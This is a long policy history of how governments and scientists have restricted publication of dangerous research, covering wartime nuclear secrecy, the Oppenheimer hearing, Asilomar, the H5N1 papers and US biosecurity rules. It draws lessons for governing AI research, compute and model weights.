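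Two papers showed why scientists could not rely on each author to judge what was safe to publish. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that a nuclear reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Turner had not realised that he was describing a route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process. They had not connected their work with fission research. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

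Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review through the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Weart dates his proposal to around the beginning of June, but *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 public account of the bomb project, dates it to April. Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. Committee members circulated each paper by mail for comments, then released or withheld it. Only a limited number of researchers could read the withheld papers. Breit expected to publish them eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

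The system worked within weeks, without a law or government participation. It protected authors' claims to their discoveries, and its reviewers understood the field. By then German troops had defeated France, and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Authors were still in a weak position. They could refuse to take part, but they had few other places to publish once the main editors had agreed to the system. Some of the physicists who could read the withheld papers were working on the same problems as the authors.

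### Whether silence misled German physicists

The strongest claim that this secrecy worked concerns graphite. Many reactors need a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, and the result suggested that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the figure secret after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, also asked him to.

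In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from his own measurements that graphite would not work. German researchers instead concentrated on heavy water, a rare form of water they obtained from Norway. *Piles of piles (2020)*, a comparison of wartime reactor research, describes how Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

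Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this account. They translated the German reports and checked the wartime measurements against modern simulations. Bothe had tested the purest carbon that German industry made in bulk, but it contained more impurities than any graphite considered for Fermi's experiments. He misunderstood some of his results, but he was right that the material was impractical. Rudolf Peierls, who worked on the Allied bomb, also attributed Bothe's result to impurities rather than faulty measurements, according to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020).

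German officials knew about the problem when they made their decision. A physicist in Göttingen had found the impurities a few months after Bothe's experiment. In February 1942 an army review acknowledged them but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon. Graphite was made from coke, which steelmakers also needed and German industry was already short of. American physicists had also seriously considered giving up on graphite, until they learned of an exceptionally pure raw material from Pennsylvania.

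Park and colleagues also show that Fermi and Anderson's secret result was probably too favourable because of experimental errors. A repeat of the measurement in 1942 gave a figure about 60 per cent higher. If Fermi and Anderson had published their original figure, German physicists might have looked harder for pure graphite, but they would still have lacked the Pennsylvanian material.

Germany also did not make the effort needed to turn a hint into a weapon. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's argument that Nazi officials and German scientists did not expect nuclear weapons in time to use them in the war, so they never started an equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Withholding the measurement was a precaution with little downside under wartime uncertainty, but on the present evidence it probably did not prevent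 a German bomb.

### What the missing papers revealed

American secrecy about nuclear research helped alert the Soviet Union to work on a bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that papers on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He inferred that western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

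Flerov had experienced the silence himself when no American responded to his 1940 discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Igor Golovin, who worked with the later head of the Soviet bomb programme, counted this among the reasons that Soviet scientists suspected a bomb project. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books relays his remark from a book by the American weapons scientist Herbert York. Readers outside the field could also notice a change, because TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little new, nonsecret research to print that it appeared once a month instead of twice.

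Bostrom calls this danger an attention hazard. Withholding the papers kept the technical details secret, but a knowledgeable reader could tell from their absence which subject mattered. Scientists reveal less if they keep publishing harmless work on a subject, although somebody then has to decide which work is harmless.

Flerov's letter was one of several warnings. *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how Soviet agents learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. According to an archive's introduction to a letter from Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet programme, the programme began on a small scale in late 1942 or early 1943, after scientists and intelligence reports had prompted Stalin to act. Openly published science had contributed earlier. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of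 USSR*, written in February 1941, urged military work on atomic energy and referred to recent research papers, most of them published abroad.

### Information that is born secret

After World War II, American scientists campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they feared that an earlier bill giving the military oversight of nuclear policy would endanger future research. Congress gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but it also wrote the wartime project's secrecy into peacetime law.

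An early version of the bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information", which favoured releasing nuclear knowledge as liberally as national policy allowed. In the final law, according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress replaced it with a section called "Control of Information". The new section created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Such data was "born secret", meaning that it was secret from the moment someone thought of it or wrote it down, even if that person had never worked for the government or seen a secret document. It stayed secret unless the AEC released it.

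Congress chose this default before it knew what atomic energy would be used for. In the opening findings of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it acknowledged that nobody could yet determine the effects of using atomic energy for civilian purposes. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* notes that the Manhattan Project treated all its information as secret from the moment it was created, and that people gave little thought to principles for classifying it until they began to consider releasing some of it.

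Scientists often could not tell which findings they were allowed to publish. In *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The manuscript soon became a test of how freely people could discuss nuclear matters. US law stopped the government from sharing nuclear information with Britain, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain started its own programme and tested a weapon in 1952.

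Officials later relaxed the rule for some methods of separating isotopes, the different forms of an element. Research on most newer methods can now stay unclassified until it shows "reasonable potential" to produce practical quantities of nuclear material. This gives scientists more freedom at the start, but someone must notice when the work crosses the threshold. An AI laboratory would face the same difficulty if it published early research and restricted it only once the results became dangerous.

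### The Soviet test and the release of reactor science

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. American intelligence analysts had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. Espionage was one reason the test came earlier than they expected. The *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* shows that the Soviet security chief was already reporting to the secret police chief in October 1944 on efforts to learn about uranium work abroad. The most important spy was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had passed British security vetting and came to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory with the British team. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American bomb, which they largely copied.

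Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have pushed the test back to about 1950 or 1951, a valuable but temporary delay. Fuchs could supply information, but the Soviet government needed about four more years, a huge industrial effort and many forced labourers to get the uranium, reactors and factories.

Once several countries had their own programmes, keeping reactor science secret became harder to justify. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a plan for countries to cooperate on civilian uses of atomic energy such as electricity and medicine. Congress revised the Atomic Energy Act the next year. The revised text, reproduced by the legal database Casemine, called for the sharing of scientific information on atomic energy to be "permitted and encouraged", because progress depends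 on free criticism, but it kept the category of Restricted Data. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented reactor research that their governments had kept secret.

The policy helped many countries train scientists and build civilian reactors, but it also spread the means to make weapons material. India used a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to produce the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion in 1974. The published science mattered, but India also received equipment, materials and training. These are harder to obtain than papers, and suppliers can attach conditions to them and inspect how countries use them.

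### What three physicists could learn from public sources

Keeping parts of a weapon design secret is useful only if outsiders cannot work them out. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested whether they could in the Nth Country Experiment, named after the worry that an unknown number of further countries might build bombs. National Security Archive (2025), a collection of declassified documents at George Washington University, gives the fullest public account.

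Livermore gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. They had to design a weapon powerful enough to affect a small country's foreign relations, using only public information and unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that an expert's facial expression could not give them a clue. In April 1967, after about three person-years of work, they submitted a final design for a hypothetical test.

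A senior Livermore scientist told Dobson that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department announcement also described the design as workable. However, Wellerstein's *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* argues that the public evidence does not prove this. Censors removed the main technical conclusions from the report, and what remains of an internal critique questions whether the designers' confidence was justified. The phrase "on the same order of magnitude" also allows for a much smaller explosion.

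Even if the design would have worked, the experiment doesn't show that just anyone could have produced it. The laboratory chose people it estimated were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They also didn't have to build anything. The report estimated that plants to make the material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run them. Wellerstein also stresses the gap between designing a weapon on paper and producing one.

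The three physicists had to hold security clearances throughout, because anything they invented about weapons would be classified from the moment it existed. The Department of Energy still withholds their list of sources. The sources were all public, but the list would show which ones were useful.

### The Progressive case

The argument about public sources went to court in 1979, after the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist who had worked from unclassified sources. The editors believed that secrecy prevented citizens from debating nuclear weapons policy and the nuclear industry's safety. They pointed to accidents and radioactive contamination that the public had heard little about.

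The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act to stop publication. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, granted a preliminary injunction, although American courts very rarely block a publication in advance. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war. By this reasoning, a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh almost any ordinary public interest. Bostrom's case for restriction rests on the same logic.

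The editors had trouble contesting the government's claim that the article was dangerous because some of the evidence was secret. Defence lawyers with clearances could read it but not discuss it with their clients. By suing, the government also showed the world that it considered the article important. In September a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter from another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

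No appeals court ruled on the injunction, which delayed *The Progressive*'s article by about six months, and American courts have still not settled whether Congress can make a private citizen's idea secret from the moment they think of it. The case is poor evidence of how much danger publication caused, because other countries already had hydrogen bombs and nobody knows whether a new programme used the article. It is more useful as an example of procedure, in which a judge can review an official's claim of danger but the people affected may be unable to see the evidence against them.

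### How Oppenheimer lost his clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory and later chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee. In October 1949, after the Soviet test, the committee advised against an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman decided to go ahead. Oppenheimer's advice made him powerful enemies, including Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the AEC in 1953.

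In December 1953 the AEC suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Most of its charges concerned his past associations with communists and false statements he had made to security officers. Officials had known about much of this when they cleared him in 1947. The AEC also cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A board could fairly examine his honesty with security officers, but by including his advice in the charges, the AEC made it hard to separate the security case from the punishment for dissent.

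A three-member board held a closed hearing in April and May 1954. The AEC's lawyer had a clearance and could study secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers, who had no clearance, could not see. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had also been listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future participation.

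The AEC upheld the result by four votes to one, a day before Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired. The majority based its decision on his character and associations and not on his advice about the bomb. Henry Smyth, the author of the Smyth Report, was the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer. In December 2022 the Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules.

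Oppenheimer kept his post at a research institute in Princeton and could still give speeches. But he could no longer read the secret reports behind weapons policy, so he could not challenge officials using their own evidence or advise them from inside the government. Other cleared scientists could see that they might lose their access too if they criticized policy. Vetting had also failed by clearing Fuchs, who gave away the bomb's design.

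### An early plan to control materials instead of knowledge

Eight years before the hearing, Oppenheimer had helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, which offered an alternative to control by secrecy. It was named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who led its group of expert advisers. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries, universities and companies could do less dangerous work, including much research and the production of medical isotopes.

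*Liminal 1946 (2013)*, a history of that year's debates, describes a plan to control the bomb by controlling physical materials rather than through secrecy. The international authority it proposed would still have needed inspectors. But if only the authority could legally run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found one elsewhere would not have to prove what its owner intended. The plan also called for the authority to do its own research, so that its staff would recognise new dangers, and to spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the seizure would warn the others, which would still have plants of their own.

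Under the plan, the United States would have released its secrets in stages as the system took shape, and kept its bombs during the transition. President Truman and his more hawkish advisers disliked the proposal. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, added punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, rejected the plan, and both countries continued their programmes. It therefore remains unknown whether shared ownership would have prevented an arms race.

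Governments later adopted a weaker form of material control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now inspects declared nuclear material in most countries, but it does not own the mines or plants.

### What carries over to AI

Control of nuclear material is possible because of its physical properties, which AI shares only in part:

| | Fissile material | Computing for AI | Published methods and model weights |
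|---|---|---|---|
| How someone gets more | Mines and processes it in specialised plants | Buys chips or rents them from a data centre | Reads a paper or copies a file |
| What inspectors can check | Amounts, radiation and seals | Chip sales, locations and electricity use, but less easily what the chips are doing | Very little once a copy has left |
| What the owner notices after a theft | Some of the stock is missing | Chips are missing, or a customer has misused rented time | Perhaps nothing, because the original is still there |
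| How the amount needed for danger changes | Hardly at all | Falls as methods improve | One copy is enough |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, which is reasonable for large data centres because few companies can make advanced chips and big clusters use a lot of electricity. But ordinary businesses use the same chips, whereas comparatively few organisations have a legitimate reason to handle bomb-grade material. A company can also rent its chips to someone in another country without moving them.

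Limits on computing also become less effective as AI methods improve, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. Limits on fissile material do not have this problem, because the amount needed for a bomb changes little from year to year.

A trained model's weights are more useful to a thief than a bomb design. After Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, it still had to build the industry to make the bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights needs enough computing to run the model, but this is much less than its developer used to train it. A stolen training method is closer to Fuchs's information, since the thief still needs the computing to use it. The nuclear record therefore supports strong security for the weights of dangerous models better than it supports secrecy for every general method.

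Breit's voluntary review would also be hard to copy. In 1940 a few journal editors controlled what most physicists could read, and the war gave them a common enemy. AI researchers can post papers online without an editor's approval, and several of the leading laboratories compete for the same customers. Joliot's condition still matters because laboratories that agree to withhold a method gain little time if a capable laboratory outside the agreement publishes it.

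No American law makes AI research secret from the moment it is created, and federal policy protects unclassified fundamental research. Laboratories can still create problems similar to those of nuclear secrecy through contracts and internal access rules. If an employee who warns about a model loses access to its test results, they may still speak, but the company can answer that they no longer know the facts. A review body could reduce this problem by letting the critic's representative see the same evidence as the laboratory's representative, which Oppenheimer's lawyers could not do.

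## What publication review did in biological research

Pathogens are harder for inspectors to track than enriched uranium, because they multiply and because hospitals, universities and vaccine companies have good reasons to keep them. Governments have therefore controlled dangerous biology mostly by restricting scientists' experiments, papers or funding. AI research is closer to biology than to nuclear physics in this respect, because the dangerous part is often a method that many laboratories could use.

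### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that the bacteria might escape and spread harmful genes. In April 1974, Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had postponed an experiment of his own, gathered a small group of leading scientists in Massachusetts. An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference*, lists their three requests: a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to draft guidelines.

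The moratorium covered experiments that would give bacteria new toxin genes or new resistance to antibiotics, and some work with DNA from animal viruses. It did not restrict publication. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard had failed to get everyone to comply in 1939, but Berg's group asked for less. It asked scientists to delay experiments until a conference the following February, not to withhold results they already had.

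About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with some lawyers and journalists present. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed containment suited to its risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) records that the organisers revised the statement after the meeting and a committee approved the summary in May 1975.

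The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They also kept the decision among scientists, many of whom wanted to do the experiments. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged this by suspending the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months. A board of local residents heard from both sides, then recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

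NIH turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound institutions that received NIH funding, and private companies followed them voluntarily. The feared harm did not appear, so NIH relaxed the requirements in steps from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no federal approval. NIH could do this because research continued under containment, which let officials learn how risky the work was. A ban on publication produces no such evidence, since nobody sees what readers would have done with the paper.

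NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. Its draft policy of August 2026 would extend coverage to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Universities would also have to list current members of their biosafety committees online, according to an NIH comparison table (2026).

### The Fink report and a national advisory board

Asilomar dealt with accidents. Deliberate misuse became a more urgent concern in the United States after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. The National Research Council, which had run Breit's review of fission papers in 1940, set up a committee led by MIT geneticist Gerald Fink. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, identified seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as work that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread.

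The Fink committee wanted several layers of review. University biosafety committees would examine risky experiments before they began, and scientists and journal editors would decide what to publish, without government censorship. A national board of scientists and security experts would advise everyone involved.

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004. The board can recommend that a journal withhold a paper, but it cannot block publication. Its first prominent case was a 2005 paper on the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. *Science* had already accepted the paper when health officials asked the board to examine it, and the board approved it within days. The government was much slower to require the early local review that the Fink committee had recommended. The board proposed a framework for this review in 2007, but no federal policy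 followed until 2012, during a dispute that early review might have prevented.

### The H5N1 papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin led separate NIH-funded projects to find out whether this could change. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

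In December 2011 the board opposed publishing the methods because it feared that someone could use them to endanger public health, according to the medical news service MDedge. It recommended printing both papers with significant redactions and giving the full versions only to selected scientists, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

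#### The channel nobody built

The compromise depended on a way to share the details with vetted scientists, and none existed. Somebody had to decide who qualified, keep the documents and stop recipients from passing them on. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a strong claim to the information, but every extra reader made a leak more likely. US export-control law was another problem, because it exempts research that scientists intend to publish but can apply to details they withhold.

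The World Health Organization brought 22 people together in Geneva in February 2012, most of them flu researchers and health officials. They concluded that nobody could quickly set up a channel for giving the details only to people who needed them, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In December the board could recommend giving the details to those people, but by March its choice was harder because redaction would have kept the details from them too.

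#### The board's reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further scientific review and revision.

The board had new information, including clarifications from the authors, advice from flu specialists, unpublished epidemiological data and security briefings (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, *NIH Statement*, 2012). According to the veterinary magazine dvm360, the board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable dangerous misuse, and that knowing about specific mutations might improve international surveillance.

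Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained to NIH that the meeting had favoured publication and that some of the experts it heard had an interest in the outcome. His letter became public only because somebody leaked it. Outsiders could not test his complaint properly because they had not seen the full papers or the security evidence. The board changed its mind after the papers, the evidence and the practical options had all changed, so the reversal is weak evidence that its first recommendation was wrong.

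#### The Dutch export licence

CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that NIH accepted the board's advice in April, but that the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from sending his revised paper to *Science*. Fouchier first said he would submit it without a licence. He then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

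Fouchier's employer challenged the licence requirement in court. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, and an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government may require a licence to publish a scientific paper. The scientists had a right to challenge the government, but the first ruling came more than a year after the paper was published.

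Nobody has publicly linked an attack or an outbreak to either paper. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people have both the skill and the desire to misuse such work, and a longer delay might have changed nothing. The benefits are also uncertain. Health agencies have used the reported mutations to assess new strains, but critics doubt that these experiments were necessary for surveillance.

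### Why review came so late

Fouchier had told many people about his results before anyone asked the board to review them. Tiki-Toki's *H5N1*, an unofficial timeline, shows that he submitted his manuscript and presented the work at a conference, and that science magazines covered it, before he informed NIH and the Dutch government. NIH then requested a review. The board could still try to protect the details, but any flu laboratory in the world could already learn that the experiment had worked.

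The funding rules made this likely. NIH judged grant applications mainly on scientific merit and had no routine procedure for asking whether a successful result would be safe to publish. Scientists who raised the question risked losing the grant. By the time a project was finished, the researchers had spent years on it and needed to publish.

Earlier review saves everyone work, because a funder can ask for a safer design before anyone has done the experiment. But it is less accurate, because a committee reading a proposal has to guess the result, while an editor can read it in the paper. The Fink committee proposed reviewing at both stages, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

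### US rules from 2012 to 2026

The day before the board reversed itself, the US government told agencies to review the risks of research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Later rules moved the main decision further towards the start of a project:

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Institutional policy | Universities must review their own research on the listed agents |
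| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops funding experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | New federal guidance | A health department panel reviews such proposals before funding, and the pause ends |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Many more pathogens and kinds of experiment need review, from May 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | The government suspends funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and orders another new policy |
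| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | The suspension becomes a permanent ban, with review of borderline projects |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute is about the small part that makes pathogens more dangerous.

The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed staff to anthrax. It stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. The others stayed paused for three years, longer than many junior researchers' contracts.

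The panel that replaced the pause was hard to challenge because the health department did not name its reviewers or publish their reasons. In 2019 *Science* revealed that the department had approved two H5N1 projects without announcing it, one in each of the laboratories from the 2011 dispute. Some critics thought the experiments too dangerous, but even people willing to accept them could not see how the panel had weighed the risks. The secrecy made these approvals as hard for outsiders to contest as a secret ban would have been.

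COGR, an association of research institutions, warned that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments under review and places substantial new burdens on universities. Universities spent a year preparing for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed the executive order the day before, and NIH then dropped its plans for the policy and refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to NIH's *Implementation Update*.

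According to the University of Maine's *research compliance* page, NIH announced in June 2025 that it would end funding for such work in countries of concern or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend funding elsewhere until a new policy took effect. *Science* reported in July that NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The order called for the new policy within 120 days, but the government took more than fourteen months.

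#### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that is likely to change a biological agent in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that most of the seven appeared in the Fink report.

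Scientists must state in writing whether a proposal could fall into a prohibited category. If it could, a university committee of at least five experts assesses the risks and benefits. A national review body of officials and outside specialists then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish an annual report on its recommendations. These requirements make it more open than the 2017 panel, but the funding agencies set it up, and the policy gives a rejected scientist no right of appeal.

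Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say the rules do not apply to their work, so any single false statement will probably go unaudited that year. Severe penalties partly make up for this. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpectedly dangerous result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, and so can their institution. These penalties also give an honest scientist good reason to abandon a project when they are unsure whether the rules apply to it.

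Earlier rules used lists of pathogens, while this policy covers experiments based on what they might lead to. Wain-Hobson welcomes the change because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. But a list makes it easier for scientists to tell whether the rules cover their work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will confuse researchers. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are so broad that shutting the work down would impede the response to future outbreaks.

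Publication review is still voluntary, though the policy suggests that journals consider stricter checks for borderline papers. The policy does not cover purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part. A scientist may therefore use AI to design a new virus, but the rules apply once a federally funded project proposes to make it. A group of officials will monitor AI in biology instead, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Privately funded laboratories are not restricted unless they also take federal money, and even then the policy mainly requires them to report on their private projects.

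The policy has not ended the uncertainty for researchers. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, still included no NIH instructions for carrying out the policy, although the 120-day deadline had passed. Projects that NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained paused.

### A warning about mirror life

The public argument about the H5N1 experiments began only after they were complete. In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to start a debate at a much earlier stage of research, about "mirror" bacteria that nobody can yet make. The main molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror organism would be built from the opposite versions. The scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants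 with little resistance. They urged laboratories not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the attempt.

Some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life themselves. The group estimated that it was at least ten years away, which meant that few scientists had to abandon a finished result. They published a long technical report so that others could check their reasoning. Publishing it drew attention to the danger, but they judged that open criticism was worth the risk. They did not want to restrict individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. It will be difficult to decide which steps towards a whole organism to prohibit, because some also help to make those drugs.

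The warning has affected policy in the United States. A footnote in the July 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal agencies cannot fund it. Other countries and private funders can still decide for themselves.

### Vetted readers for a study of AI-designed toxins

In October 2025 *Science* published a study that used the kind of channel nobody managed to build for H5N1. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere had used AI to redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, then tested whether the screening software that DNA companies use would flag orders for the new versions. It missed many. The researchers privately warned the companies and software makers and spent months helping to improve the software before publishing. The improved software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

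The paper describes the problem and the fix, but IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the most sensitive data and methods. Scientists who want them must give their identity, institution and purpose, and experts decide what they may see. More hazardous material requires stricter checks, and recipients sign an agreement limiting its use. The arrangement includes funding to keep it running and a way to release material once it is no longer dangerous.

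Readers who want to repeat the work have to apply and wait, and a scientist without a recognised institution may find it harder to qualify. These burdens are modest compared with losing a project. The channel's task was also easier than the one for H5N1, because its main users were a fairly small group of companies and specialists who screen DNA. A cheaper way to train AI models would interest thousands of developers, and a panel that vetted them all would have to decide which companies could compete.

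### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often buy synthetic genes from specialist firms. Checking those orders stops some misuse even if a hostile reader has the relevant paper, because the reader still has to get the DNA.

Many firms began screening voluntarily. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, traces how this practice became government policy with support from both US parties and industry. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules.

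A US federal policy of 5 November 2026 makes screening of DNA orders compulsory for much publicly funded research. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements. Federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised.

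The rules do not fully apply yet. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH-funded laboratories have until July 2027 to switch to certified DNA suppliers and until October 2027 for machines. Most scientists will have to keep some records and choose from fewer suppliers, but university biosafety officers will have much more to do.

Under the policy, private laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, so NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes experts with other objections. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a determined buyer could get around the minimum length. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford still calls the move from voluntary to verified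 screening real progress.

### Grading biological data by hazard

AI developers have begun to restrict the biological data they train their models on. Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025, was trained on DNA from across the living world, but its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on such viruses. Omitting data therefore protects an open model much less if anyone can download that data elsewhere.

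In February 2026 a group of scientists proposed in *Science* to control access to the data as well. They would give biological datasets hazard levels, much like the biosafety levels of laboratories. Nearly all data would stay open. Vetted researchers could use the most dangerous sets, such as measurements of how particular changes make a virus more transmissible, on secure computers that prevent copying. The virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey want dual-use rules to account for AI too, according to a digest in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

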